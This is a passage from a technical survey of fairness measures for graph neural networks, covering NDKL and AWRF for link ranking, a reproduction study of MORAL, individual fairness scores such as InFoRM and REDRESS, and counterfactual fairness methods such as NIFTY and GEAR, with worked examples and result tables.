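Z is the sum of the weights. Suppose half of a network's edges join two men, a quarter join two women and a quarter join a man and a woman. Each of the two rankings below contains two man–man pairs, one woman–woman pair and one man–woman pair, which matches the target exactly.

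| Position | Weight | Spread-out ranking | Divergence | Men-first ranking | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | man–man | 0.69 | man–man | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.63 | man–woman | 0.35 | man–man | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.5 | woman–woman | 0.06 | woman–woman | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.43 | man–man | 0 | man–woman | 0 |

After two positions, for example, the spread-out ranking is half man–man and half man–woman. Its divergence is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.5) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.35. The weighted averages are 0.37 for the spread-out ranking and 0.50 for the men-first ranking. Both rankings have the same dyadic gap because they contain the same pairs.

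Mattos and colleagues prove that NDKL lies between 0 and ln(1/π_min), where π_min is the target share of the rarest link type. The divergence at any position is largest when every pair up to that position is of the rarest type, and NDKL is an average of these divergences, so it cannot exceed that maximum. The upper limit is ln 4, or 1.39, in the example, but would be 3.9 for a network where the rarest type makes up 2% of edges. NDKL scores from different networks are therefore not on the same scale.

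No real ranking reaches the lower limit of 0, because the first position holds a single pair, which is 100% of one type and cannot match a target with several types. The spread-out ranking has the best possible order for its four pairs and still scores 0.37. In a list of 1,000 pairs, the early positions carry much less of the total weight, so the minimum is below 0.01.

### Results on six datasets

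Mattos and colleagues tested ten methods on six datasets that fairness researchers often use. They scored the top 1,000 pairs of each ranking with NDKL and with precision, the share of those pairs that were real links. Their own method, MORAL, trains a separate model for each link type and then builds the ranking one position at a time, adding a pair of the type that brings the mix closest to the target.

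| Dataset | Inter-group links | Intra-group links, by group | NDKL, other methods | NDKL, MORAL | Precision, MORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 42% | 44%, 14% | 0.05–0.21 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Credit | 12% | 86%, 2% | 0.03–0.80 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| German | 20% | 61%, 19% | 0.04–0.11 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| NBA | 27% | 63%, 10% | 0.06–0.20 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Pokec-n | 5% | 66%, 29% | 0.06–0.23 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
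| Pokec-z | 5% | 58%, 37% | 0.06–0.26 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

MORAL had the lowest NDKL on every dataset, as expected, because it minimises at each position the same divergence that NDKL adds up. GRAPHAIR, an earlier fairness method, had a dyadic gap close to zero but a much higher NDKL on two datasets. Its dyadic gap was 0.00 and its NDKL 0.67 on Credit, compared with 0.01 and 0.26 on Pokec-z.

In a separate test, Mattos and colleagues chose the mix of pairs that gives the smallest possible dyadic gap and put those pairs in the best and worst orders. The dyadic gap was the same for both orders, but NDKL differed greatly between them on all six datasets.

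Each user of a social network sees only the suggestions that involve her, so NDKL computed on one list for the whole network can miss differences between users. The list can have the right mix of intra-group and inter-group links while some users receive only intra-group suggestions and others only inter-group ones.

### What the reproduction found

Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, repeated the experiments with MORAL and three of the other methods. They found that the published code did not match the paper in several places:

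- It computed the target mix from the labels of nodes instead of the types of links.
- It computed the dyadic gap from the sensitive attribute of only one of the two nodes in a pair.
- MORAL's ranking step compared raw counts with the target instead of proportions.
- For the two Pokec networks, the sensitive attribute was sometimes gender and sometimes region.

The NDKL code was missing. Mattos and colleagues supplied it on request, but it also differed from their formula, so the original NDKL values are unreliable as absolute numbers.

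The Pokec error greatly changes the target. Oldenburg and colleagues found that 54% of the links in Pokec-n connect users of different genders. The 5% in the original table is presumably the share of links between regions. Their own paper has a similar error, with one table giving 5% for Pokec-z and another implying 55%.

A reproduction study corrected the original code and upheld the three main claims: that the dyadic gap can hide differences in exposure, that NDKL detects them, and that MORAL reduces them with little loss of precision. MORAL's NDKL was 0.01 or lower on all six datasets. The other methods did much better than in the original study, with NDKL between 0.01 and 0.04. Some of the original precision scores were implausibly low. After the correction, the precision of DetConstSort, a re-ranking method, rose from 0.00 to 0.97 on Facebook, and FairAdj's rose from 0.54 to 0.99 on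 German.

Their evidence that the dyadic gap hides bias is weaker than it looks, because they computed the gap from the average scores of the pairs within the top 1,000. Those pairs all have high scores, so the intra-group and inter-group averages are bound to be close, whatever the mix of pairs. A gap based on prediction rates would at least change if intra-group pairs displaced inter-group ones.

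The choice of test pairs also makes the NDKL scores hard to interpret. The test used unconnected pairs selected so that each link type had the same share as among the real edges, so every method ranked candidates that already had the target mix. By the formula, putting such candidates in random order would give an NDKL of about 0.02 on Facebook, because the first few positions deviate from the target by chance. FairAdj, DetConstSort and FairWalk, a method based on random walks, all scored 0.02 there. The test does not show how far a method's ranking would stray from the target if it chose from all unconnected pairs, as a real recommender does, because their mix can be very different.

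### A second measure and the peak near 0.6

Since MORAL is built around the same divergence as NDKL, Oldenburg and colleagues also used attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF). It uses the same position weights as NDKL but makes only one comparison, at the end of the list. Each link type's share of attention is the sum of the weights of the positions it occupies, divided by the total weight of all positions. AWRF is the sum of the absolute differences between these shares and the target shares.

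In the four-pair example, man–man pairs receive 56% of the attention in the spread-out ranking and 64% in the men-first ranking, against a target of 50%. AWRF is 0.12 for the spread-out ranking and 0.27 for the men-first one. A third ranking, with the woman–woman pair first, then the man–woman pair and then both man–man pairs, has nearly the same AWRF as men-first (0.28) but a much worse NDKL (0.72 against 0.50). NDKL penalises a ranking more for putting a rare pair type at the top than for putting a common one there, so it is harsher on rankings that favour small groups.

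MORAL's AWRF was between 0.001 and 0.003 on the six datasets, compared with 0.011 to 0.123 for the other methods. Oldenburg and colleagues take this as evidence that MORAL is not merely gaming NDKL, though they note that the evidence covers only exposure-based measures. Both measures use the same target, so a method that reproduces the target mix throughout the ranking will score well on both. The two measures can still rank other methods differently. On Pokec-n, DetConstSort did better than FairWalk on NDKL (0.02 against 0.03) but worse on AWRF (0.12 against 0.06).

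They then tested MORAL on synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes, varying the size of the minority and how strongly each group preferred its own members. The node features were random numbers, so only the edges carried information about the groups. For most minority sizes, NDKL and AWRF both peaked where sensitive homophily, the share of intra-group edges, was about 0.6, although the homophily expected by chance differed. They attribute this to many link types competing for a limited number of positions in networks with medium homophily, and suggest starting audits for exposure bias with such networks.

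The arithmetic of NDKL may explain the peak better. A ranking cannot match the target in its first positions, and the mismatch is largest when no link type dominates. MORAL's scores on the real datasets fit this exactly:

| Dataset | Share of the most common link type | NDKL of MORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 87% | 0.0038 |
| Airport routes | 68% | 0.0053 |
| NBA | 63% | 0.0059 |
| German | 61% | 0.0068 |
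| Pokec-z | 55% | 0.0071 |
| Pokec-n | 54% | 0.0073 |
| Chameleon | 50% | 0.0074 |
| Facebook | 44% | 0.0084 |

Oldenburg and colleagues added two of the datasets, airport routes and Chameleon (the network of Wikipedia pages). The share for Pokec-z comes from its homophily. The less dominant the most common type is, the higher the score, without exception. The scores were identical to four decimal places across three training runs, which suggests that they depend on the target mix and hardly at all on the model.

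With two groups of equal size, the three link types are equally common when sensitive homophily is two thirds. With a tiny minority, links within it are so rare that only the other two types matter, and these are equally common when homophily is one half. A peak in the score near 0.6 lies between these two values. The peak probably reflects the lowest score that any ranking could get on those graphs. If so, it is no reason to expect more bias in networks with medium homophily.

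Similar caution applies to the test with more than two groups. Oldenburg and colleagues divided the people in Credit into up to ten age bands, giving up to 55 link types. NDKL and AWRF rose steadily with the number of link types, while the dyadic gap stayed near 0.0001. The researchers acknowledge that part of the rise in NDKL comes from how it adds up deviations.

### The existing network as the target

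The most important limit of NDKL and AWRF, as both papers use them, is that their target is the mix of links the network already has. If women in a professional network have few links to each other because employers long kept them out, a recommender that continues the pattern gets a good (low) score. Oldenburg and colleagues accordingly describe the aim as non-amplification. A low score shows that the ranking does not shift the mix further, but it is not evidence that the mix is just.

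Dyadic parity and NDKL can set conflicting targets. On Cora, about 82% of all pairs of papers have different topics, so dyadic parity over all pairs requires about 82% of predicted links to connect different topics. The target for NDKL is 19%, the share among existing citations, so a list that meets either target badly misses the other. On UNC28, friendships between women and men are nearly as common as chance would produce. The targets there are 49% for dyadic parity and 45% for NDKL, so the choice of measure matters much less.

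For citations, 19% is the more sensible goal, because papers mostly cite work on their own topic for good reasons. For friend or job recommendations in a segregated network, preserving the current mix means preserving the segregation. In the formulas for NDKL and AWRF, π can be any distribution over the link types, not only the existing mix. Setting it to each type's share of all possible pairs would give a version of parity that accounts for rank and keeps the subgroups separate. Oldenburg and colleagues recommend that future work compare fairness objectives based on different values.

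## Individual fairness measures

Group measures average over many people, so a lender can approve women and men at the same rate and still make opposite decisions about two almost identical applicants. Individual fairness measures compare pairs of people instead and need no sensitive attribute.

Dwork and colleagues' rule, that two people's chances may differ by no more than the distance between them, is a Lipschitz condition. Such a condition limits how much an output may change when the input changes a little. In its general form, it requires for every pair of individuals i and j that

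$$D(f(i), f(j)) \le L \cdot d(i,j)$$

Here f(i) is the prediction for individual i, D is the distance between two predictions, d is the distance between the two individuals, and the constant L converts one scale into the other. The original rule sets L = 1. Two applicants at a distance of 0 must then get the same probability of approval, while two applicants at a distance of 1 or more can get any predictions.

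### The InFoRM bias score

The Lipschitz condition gives a yes or no for each pair, but a measure for a whole model has to combine the pairs. Kang, He and colleagues (2020), in *InFoRM*, did this for graphs. They start from a similarity matrix S, in which the entry S_ij is zero or positive and is larger the more alike nodes i and j are. If Y_i is the model's output for node i, such as its class probabilities, the requirement is

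$$\|Y_i - Y_j\|^2 \le \frac{\epsilon}{S_{ij}}$$

where ε is a tolerance. This is a Lipschitz condition in which 1/S_ij serves as the distance between the nodes. Very similar nodes face a tight limit, and a pair with S_ij = 0 faces none.

Kang and colleagues thought it too strict to demand this of every pair, so they relaxed it to a limit on the total. Multiplying both sides by S_ij and adding up over all i and j gives

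$$\sum_i \sum_j S_{ij}\,\|Y_i - Y_j\|^2 \le m\epsilon$$

where m is the number of non-zero entries in S. The sum includes each pair twice, once as (i, j) and once as (j, i), and half of it is the bias score. For a model with one output y_i per node, expanding the square gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sum_j S_{ij}(y_i-y_j)^2 = \sum_i d_i y_i^2 - \sum_i\sum_j S_{ij}\,y_i y_j = y^T(D-S)\,y$$

Here d_i is the sum of row i of S, and D (now a matrix, not a distance) has these sums on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix D − S is the Laplacian of S, written L_S. If the model has several outputs per node, one adds up the same expression for each of them, which is the trace in

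$$\text{Bias}(Y,S) = \mathrm{Tr}(Y^T L_S Y)$$

The compact formula is a sum of squared differences between outputs, weighted by similarity. Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, use the same identity and interpret it using a second graph, whose edges join similar people. The score is low if predictions change little along those edges. They also tested the full Lipschitz condition, which restricts dissimilar pairs too. It pushed the corrected predictions far from the original model's and hurt performance. This is a practical argument for restricting only similar pairs.

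A pair of similar people with opposite predictions, 0 and 1, adds as much to the bias score as 100 equally similar pairs whose predictions differ by 0.1. The score also grows with the number of similar pairs. *Bridging the Fairness Divide* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 899.54 for a GCN on Pokec-n and 17.87 on NBA, the small network of basketball players, but this is hardly evidence that the first model is fifty times as unfair. The survey by Dong and colleagues lists an alternative called consistency, which does not grow with the number of similar pairs. It equals 1 minus the average absolute difference between predictions, weighted by S.

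The bias score also depends on the scale of the outputs. If a model's raw scores are positive for approval and negative for refusal, dividing them all by ten changes no decisions but makes the bias score a hundred times smaller. A model that gives everyone the same output has a bias of 0 whatever S contains.

### How the choice of S changes the result

In the eight-node example, one model uses only the features. The other averages within each fully connected group, so every node in A gets a value of 0.6 and every node in B gets 0.475. The table shows the bias scores of both models under three definitions of similarity, where S_ij is 1 for similar pairs and 0 for the rest.

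| Model | Similar if connected within a group | Similar if features are equal | Similar if true labels are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | 1.95 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Averaging within groups | 0 | 0.031 | 0.125 |

If S comes from the edges, the averaging model is perfectly fair, even though its ΔSP is 1, because all connected nodes have the same value. If S comes from the features, the result reverses. A4 and B4 both have a feature of 0.2, but the averaging model gives them 0.6 and 0.475, so this pair contributes (0.6 − 0.475)² ≈ 0.016. A3 and B2, which both have a feature of 0.6, contribute the same amount. In both pairs, the model assigns 1 to the node from A and 0 to the node from B.

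The true labels show another weakness of the score. A1, A2, B1 and B2 all deserve approval, but the averaging model approves only the first two and still has a much lower score than the features-only model. Its values of 0.6 and 0.475 are close together, and the score does not depend on the threshold between them. If the scores were computed from the yes-or-no decisions, they would be 3 for the features-only model and 8 for the averaging model, which would reverse the order again.

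A GNN has an advantage when S comes from the edges, because message passing already pulls the values of connected nodes together. Kang and colleagues found that penalising the bias score in spectral clustering, a standard way of dividing a graph into communities, is the same as running ordinary spectral clustering on the graph with S's links added to its edges. Enforcing individual fairness therefore amounts to more smoothing over the pairs that S marks as similar.

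### Comparing ranked lists

Dong, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Fairness for Graph Neural Networks*, rejected absolute distances for two reasons. Distances between people and distances between predictions come in different units, which makes L hard to choose. A fixed limit also ignores how near or far a person's other pairings are. In their example, node 4 has the output closest to node 1's, but this pair breaks the condition. Node 4 is the second farthest from node 2, yet that pair satisfies it.

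For each node, REDRESS, the method of Dong, Kang and colleagues, ranks all other nodes twice, once by their similarity to it in S and once by how similar their outputs are to its own. The predictions are individually fair if the two rankings match for every node. An exact match is unrealistic for a large graph, so the method compares only the top k places, usually ten. This also fits the original principle, which concerns only people who are similar.

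The main score is NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a standard measure for search results. In its usual form,

$$\text{NDCG@}k = \frac{1}{Z_k}\sum_{p=1}^{k}\frac{S_{i,(p)}}{\log_2(p+1)}$$

where S_{i,(p)} is the similarity between node i and the node in place p of the output list. Z_k is the same sum for the list ranked by S, so a perfect match gives 1. The position weights are the ones that NDKL uses for links.

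Suppose Ana's similarity is 0.9 to Bea, 0.5 to Cleo and 0.1 to Dan, and k is 2. The ideal ranking is Bea then Cleo, with a discounted sum of 0.9 + 0.63·0.5 = 1.22. If the model's outputs rank Cleo first and Bea second, the sum is 1.07 and NDCG@2 is 0.88. If they rank Dan first and Cleo second, NDCG@2 is 0.34. The model's score is the average NDCG@2 over all test nodes.

The other score, ERR@k (expected reciprocal rank), is based on a reader who goes down the list and is more likely to stop at a more similar node. It is the expected value of 1/r, where r is the position at which she stops. If her chance of stopping when she reaches a node is 0.9 for Bea and 0.5 for Cleo, the ideal list scores 0.925 and the swapped list 0.725.

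NDCG and ERR can rank the same model very differently. *SaGIF* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared five models on PubMed, a network of 19,717 papers, all built on SGC, a simplified GCN without the nonlinear steps. PFR, a method that transforms the features before training, had the lowest NDCG@10 (36.31 out of 100) and the highest ERR@10 (77.13).

Ranking also discards the size of the differences between outputs, which the InFoRM score takes into account. If Ana gets an approval probability of 0.9, Bea 0.5, Cleo 0.3 and Dan 0.1, Ana's list is in the right order and her NDCG is 1, the maximum. Bea, who is almost identical to Ana, may still be refused a loan. Conversely, when a confident classifier gives thousands of nodes in the same class nearly the same output, tiny differences decide which ten come first.

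The two approaches can differ on whether a model has become fairer. When Dong, Kang and colleagues trained a GCN on ACM, a network of 16,484 papers, with a penalty on the InFoRM score, its ranking-based fairness score, NDCG@10, fell from 47.33 to 39.79. They explain that the InFoRM penalty was not designed for ranking. That is a fair explanation, but anyone who wants an individually fair model still has to decide which measure to use.

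### Feature similarity and structural similarity

Dong, Kang and colleagues scored every model with two versions of S. The feature version is the cosine similarity of two nodes' features, which is high if the features have similar proportions. The structural version is the Jaccard index, the number of neighbours the two nodes share divided by the number of nodes that neighbour at least one of them.

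The two versions can give very different results, as the six borrowers show. Ana is most similar to Bea by missed payments, since neither has missed any, but most similar to Finn by the Jaccard index, although Finn missed five payments and defaulted. Ana and Finn share Cleo and Dan, two of the four contacts that either of them has, so their index is 0.5. Ana and Bea share only Cleo, and their index is 0.25. A lender that is individually fair by the structural version would have to treat Ana much like Finn.

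The results on real networks also depend heavily on the version.

| Task | Model | NDCG@10, feature version | NDCG@10, structural version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ACM papers | GCN | 47.33 | 25.42 |
| Classifying authors in Coauthor-Phy | GCN | 34.83 | 1.57 |
| Predicting links in Flickr | GCN | 13.10 | 22.35 |
| Predicting links in Flickr | GAE | 12.77 | 23.58 |

Within each row, the model and its predictions stay the same and only S differs. On Flickr, the choice of S changes which model is fairer. The GCN is fairer than GAE, a GNN that learns by reconstructing the graph's edges, when S is based on node features, but less fair when S is based on shared neighbours. The differences are small, but larger than the variation between training runs.

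Zhu, Li and colleagues measured how often the two versions agree. For each node, they listed the ten most similar nodes by features and the ten most similar by edges, using cosine similarity for both. They call the share of nodes that appear in both lists similarity consistency, so three shared nodes out of ten give a value of 0.3. Most nodes had low consistency in ACM and in two co-author networks, Coauthor-CS with 18,333 researchers and Coauthor-Phy with 34,493, which means the two lists usually contain different peers.

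Zhu, Li and colleagues then trained a GCN and an SGC model on each network, grouped the nodes by consistency level and computed NDCG@10 for each level with more than ten nodes. NDCG@10 tended to rise with consistency on all three networks, for both models and both versions of S. They conclude that individual unfairness in GNNs comes from the mismatch between features and edges.

The mechanism is plausible because averaging over neighbours gives similar nodes similar values when they share neighbours, and moves them apart when they are in different parts of the graph, as it did with A4 and B4. But the experiment shows only a correlation, because it did not change any node's consistency. Nodes with high consistency may differ in other ways, such as belonging to small, close-knit communities that any model would group together.

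Their remedy is to merge the two kinds of similarity, in one of two ways:

- Topology fusion links each node to those with the most similar features, mixes these links with the graph's own edges in equal parts, and compares the nodes' connections in the mixture.
- Feature fusion turns each node's shortest-path distances to all other nodes into a few extra features and compares the enlarged feature lists.

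Zhu, Li and colleagues use the merged matrix to train SaGIF, a GNN that keeps a separate representation of node similarity. They evaluate models with the feature version of S to keep their results comparable with earlier work. The published scores therefore don't measure any model's fairness by the merged definition, which they consider better.

The reported scores suggest that other choices matter more than the fairness method. With a GCN on ACM, SaGIF raised NDCG@10 from 33.31 to 34.23. Replacing the plain GCN with a plain SGC raised it to 57.15, and SaGIF then raised it to 63.13. The plain GCN's 33.31 is 14 points below the 47.33 that Dong, Kang and colleagues had measured for a GCN on the same network, with the same k and the feature version of S. This difference must come from details of training, and it is far larger than most of the gains from fairness methods.

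In *Individual Fairness in Graphs Using Local and Global Structural Information*, Sium, Li and Varshney also want individual fairness measures to account for graph structure, and argue that earlier work on graphs used only node features. This claim is too strong, since REDRESS includes a structural version of S. But their concern is valid, because a person's position in a network can leave a GNN with a poor representation of her, and comparing features alone won't explain why.

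### Comparing individual unfairness between groups

A low total bias can hide a concentration of unfairness in one group. Song, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *GUIDE*, build on the InFoRM score and aim to make the level of individual fairness equal across groups. To compare levels, one needs an average for each group instead of a total. Zhan and colleagues define it for group p as

$$L_p = \frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{i \in p}\sum_{j \in p} S_{ij}\,\|Y_i-Y_j\|^2$$

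where n_p is the number of pairs within the group that have a non-zero similarity.

Suppose 100 pairs of similar men have approval probabilities that differ by 0.1 within each pair, and four pairs of similar women have probabilities that differ by 0.5. If S_ij = 1 for all these pairs, each group adds 1 to the InFoRM score. But the average squared difference is 0.01 for the men and 0.25 for the women, so similar women are treated much less alike than similar men.

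A model could equalize these averages by treating similar men as erratically as similar women, so equality alone is not enough. Zhan and colleagues instead report the higher average, which they call MaxIG. Treating the better-off group worse does not lower MaxIG.

### When group and individual scores conflict

Dwork and colleagues pointed out that individual fairness and statistical parity can conflict when the groups are far apart under the chosen distance. If nobody in group A is similar to anybody in group B, a model can approve everyone in A and no one in B without treating any two similar people differently. The eight nodes with S taken from the edges are an example of this, with an individual bias of 0 and a ΔSP of 1.

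Equalizing approval rates can also break individual fairness. The features-only model approves three nodes in A and two in B. If the lender cannot afford any more loans, it has to drop a node from A. The weakest candidate there is A3, which loses its approval while B2 keeps its own, although both have a feature of 0.6.

Zhan and colleagues measured both kinds of fairness for several models on Pokec-n and two other datasets. Lower values are better in the last three columns.

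| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO | Individual bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n | GCN | 68.82 | 2.21 | 3.17 | 899.54 |
| Pokec-n | GUIDE | 69.46 | 2.95 | 0.80 | 101.77 |
| Pokec-n | FairGNN | 69.86 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 192.29 |
| Pokec-n | FairGI | 68.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 67.41 |
| NBA | GCN | 69.08 | 17.12 | 10.03 | 17.87 |
| NBA | FairGNN | 72.95 | 1.19 | 0.62 | 18.51 |
| NBA | FairGI | 73.13 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
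| Credit | GCN | 70.35 | 14.55 | 13.92 | 39.11 |
| Credit | GUIDE | 62.01 | 13.88 | 13.54 | 1.90 |
| Credit | FairGNN | 73.40 | 3.91 | 3.49 | 13.84 |
| Credit | FairGI | 74.09 | 3.84 | 2.60 | 1.84 |

GUIDE cut individual bias on Pokec-n by almost 90%, while ΔSP rose slightly and ΔEO fell. On Credit it cut individual bias by 95% and left both group gaps almost unchanged, but accuracy fell by eight points. FairGNN, which targets group fairness, cut ΔSP on NBA from 17.12 to 1.19 without improving individual bias. However, individual bias varied so much between runs (18.51 ± 23.72) that its average is unreliable. On the other two datasets FairGNN lowered both kinds of unfairness, so group and individual fairness can conflict but do not always.

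Zhan and colleagues' own method, FairGI, penalises unequal treatment of similar people only within each group, and uses a second network, as FairGNN does, to remove information about the groups. They reason that the conflict between group and individual fairness comes from comparing people across groups, so comparing them only within groups should resolve it. FairGI had the lowest individual bias on all three datasets, even when they counted pairs across groups.

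This apparent solution removes the most direct way to find discrimination, because it leaves out pairs across groups such as A4 and B4, who are alike in everything except their group. If S marks only nodes with equal features as similar, both similar pairs among the eight nodes cross the groups, so there are no pairs left to compare within groups. FairGI's low scores for the whole population are somewhat reassuring, but they may partly reflect a narrower range of outputs. FairGI could easily reach a bias of 0.08 on NBA, against 17.87 for the GCN, if its outputs all lay close together on either side of the threshold.

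When the scores conflict, which one to rely on depends on S. If S is based on information that is relevant to the decision and free of past discrimination, a large ΔSP with a low individual bias means that the groups differ in relevant ways, and closing the gap would mean treating similar people differently. If S is based on the edges of a segregated network, or on features that record earlier disadvantage, a low individual bias does not show that the model is fair. In the eight-node example, the ΔSP of 1 is more informative because, under the edge-based S, no one in A is compared with anyone in B.

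### Where the similarity matrix should come from

Dong, Kang and colleagues treat S as given and write that in practice humans determine it for each problem. But in their experiments they computed it from the data, as did Kang and colleagues and Zhu, Li and colleagues. This is convenient for testing a method, but it replaces the moral judgement in the definition with a formula.

Even minor settings in a similarity formula can change which nodes count as similar. In some of their tests, Kang and colleagues discarded all similarities below the mean plus 0.75 standard deviations. They corrected the scores of PageRank, an algorithm that ranks nodes by their connections, on a network of 7,126 users of the streaming site Twitch. One correction removed 24.7% of the bias when the similarity matrix S was based on Jaccard similarity and 62.9% when it was based on cosine similarity.

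A similarity formula also counts irrelevant features. Cosine similarity over all of a borrower's features depends on gender if gender is one of them, and otherwise on any features that correlate with it. A woman and a man with the same finances are then rated less similar than two women with the same finances, so the measure allows a larger difference between the predictions for the woman and the man.

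Petersen and colleagues describe two better sources. The first is a fair metric, a distance that gives little weight to sensitive attributes and more to those that matter for the task. Researchers can learn such a metric from data. Petersen and colleagues convert the distance into a similarity that shrinks as the distance grows and becomes zero beyond a cut-off. The second source is human judgement, where an annotator marks which pairs deserve the same treatment and S contains only ones and zeros. In their example, a model shows an advertisement for a Python programming job to Charlie and Dave but not to Alice. All three have the Python experience the job requires, so S should link them whatever else is on their CVs.

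Most people find it easier to judge whether two applicants are alike than to put a number on their similarity. But the people in the Credit dataset form about 450 million pairs, and an annotator could judge only a tiny sample of them. The bias score doesn't limit how much predictions may differ for pairs with S_ij = 0, so an unjudged pair would count the same as two people with nothing in common.

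## Counterfactual fairness measures

Counterfactual fairness compares a borrower with herself as she would have been in the other group, whereas individual fairness compares her with other people who resemble her. Researchers cannot observe this counterfactual version of her, so they have to construct it. On a graph, they must also decide whether and how her connections would differ.

### The definition

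A model is counterfactually fair to a person with features x and sensitive attribute s if, for every prediction y and every other attribute value s′,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{S\leftarrow s}=y \mid X=x, S=s) = P(\hat{Y}_{S\leftarrow s'}=y \mid X=x, S=s)$$

The subscript S←s′ means "had her attribute been s′". Both sides describe the same person, whose actual features and group appear after the vertical bar. ΔSP would instead use the other group's rate on the right-hand side.

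The required causal model consists of a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, and equations that describe the effects. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tax authority predicts fraud from income, and nationality influences income through the equation income = 0.5 + 0.2N + U. N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and U stands for everything else that affects income. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his U must be 0.2. Setting N to 0 and keeping his U gives an income of 0.7. The fraud model is fair to Bob if it gives about the same risk for an income of 0.7 as for 0.9.

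Bob's counterfactual income depends on the equation for income. If nationality added 0.4 to income instead of 0.2, Bob's U would be 0 and his counterfactual income would be 0.5.

If a woman in a network had been a man, she might have had different contacts, and those contacts might have had different features and predictions. The main counterfactual fairness measures differ in how many of these changes they allow.

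### Changing only the attribute

The simplest approach changes only the sensitive attribute. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021) flip a node's sensitive attribute, keep its other features and all edges fixed, and rerun the trained model. Their unfairness score is the percentage of test nodes whose predicted label changes. They also report an instability score, the percentage of labels that change when they add random noise to the features.

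They tested several GNNs with and without NIFTY, their method for training a model to represent a node the same way before and after the flip. The table gives some of their results on the German, Credit and Bail datasets. Bail is a graph of 18,876 US defendants grouped by race. GraphSAGE and JK are GNNs that combine information from neighbours differently from a GCN.

| Dataset | Model | Unfairness score | Instability score | ΔSP |
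|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | GCN | 21.36 | 11.84 | 41.94 |
| German | GCN with NIFTY | 1.12 | 4.48 | 15.08 |
| Bail | GCN | 9.02 | 21.97 | 8.49 |
| Bail | GraphSAGE | 6.39 | 41.24 | 1.82 |
| Bail | GraphSAGE with NIFTY | 0.46 | 25.66 | 6.43 |
| Credit | JK | 6.03 | 4.45 | 12.70 |
| Credit | JK with NIFTY | 0.02 | 0.26 | 11.77 |

The unfairness score and ΔSP can move in opposite directions. On Bail, NIFTY cut GraphSAGE's unfairness score from 6.39 to 0.46, but ΔSP rose from 1.82 to 6.43. On Credit, flipping the age group changed almost none of the NIFTY-trained JK model's predictions, but the two age groups' positive prediction rates differed by almost 12 percentage points.

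The instability score is a useful check on the unfairness score. For the GCN on Bail, random noise changed 22% of the predictions and flipping race changed only 9%. Some of that 9% are probably defendants so close to the threshold that almost any small change would move them across it. The two input changes differ in size, so one can't simply subtract one score from the other.

A more basic weakness is that a model always gets a perfect score of 0 if it does not take the sensitive attribute as an input. Agarwal and colleagues enter "N/A" for FairGNN for this reason. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer ignores race but charges more for red cars, which people of one race are more likely to drive, and this insurer would get a perfect score.

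Agarwal and colleagues also derive a limit on how far a flip can move a node's final representation. The flip changes the input by exactly 1, and each round multiplies the change by at most the norm (the largest stretching factor) of the weight matrix that the model applies to the node's own representation. The limit is therefore the product of these norms, and NIFTY rescales every such matrix to a norm of 1. But the derivation holds the neighbours' representations constant, which is correct only for the first round. By the second round, the representations of Ana's contacts depend on her flipped gender and affect her own representation.

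### Neighbours, features and edges that respond

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, raise two objections to flipping only a node's own sensitive attribute. First, the neighbours' attributes can also influence a prediction, so a bank could treat an applicant differently because of the race of her close contacts. Second, an attribute such as race can influence where people live and whom they know, so it is unrealistic to flip it and leave features and edges unchanged.

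In the example of the six borrowers, suppose gender is a feature, with 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. After one round of a GCN without W and σ, Ana's value is 0.79. It would be 0.54 if Ana were a man, and 0.50 if she stayed a woman but her three contacts all changed gender. In this example, her contacts' genders affect her value slightly more than her own gender does.

Ma and colleagues therefore define graph counterfactual fairness over the whole network. A node's representation must have the same distribution whatever attribute values all n nodes had been given. To measure violations, they compare two such assignments, s′ and s″:

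$$\delta_{CF} = |P((\hat{Y}_i)_{S\leftarrow s'} \mid X, A) - P((\hat{Y}_i)_{S\leftarrow s''} \mid X, A)|$$

Here X contains the features and A the edges of the real graph. If the sensitive attribute has two possible values, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign it to n nodes. For the 30,000 people in Credit, that number has more than 9,000 digits. Ma and colleagues try only three kinds of assignment, in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the nodes, chosen at random, have the value 1. They rebuild the graph for each, run the model on it and average the share of nodes whose predicted label changes.

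For real data, a simple fitted causal model rebuilds the graph. When a node changes groups, the model shifts its features by the difference between the two groups' average features. The model then redraws the edges, and two nodes are more likely to connect if their new features are similar. Sharing an attribute value also affects the chance of an edge, by an amount fitted to the real graph.

The training method GEAR uses a separate learned generator. For each person, it takes a subgraph of the 20 most relevant nodes and compresses it into codes that should reveal nothing about the sensitive attributes. It then reconstructs the features and edges from these codes with changed sensitive attributes, either the person's own or her neighbours'. The GNN learns to represent the person the same way in all versions.

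| Dataset | Model | δ_CF | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | GCN | 0.101 | 0.060 |
| Synthetic | FairGNN | 0.678 | 0.042 |
| Synthetic | GCN with NIFTY | 0.208 | 0.199 |
| Synthetic | GEAR | 0.002 | 0.064 |
| Bail | GCN | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Bail | FairGNN | 0.042 | 0.074 |
| Bail | GCN with NIFTY | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| Bail | GEAR | 0.003 | 0.058 |
| Credit | GCN | 0.042 | 0.108 |
| Credit | FairGNN | 0.105 | 0.187 |
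| Credit | GCN with NIFTY | 0.004 | 0.106 |
| Credit | GEAR | 0.001 | 0.104 |

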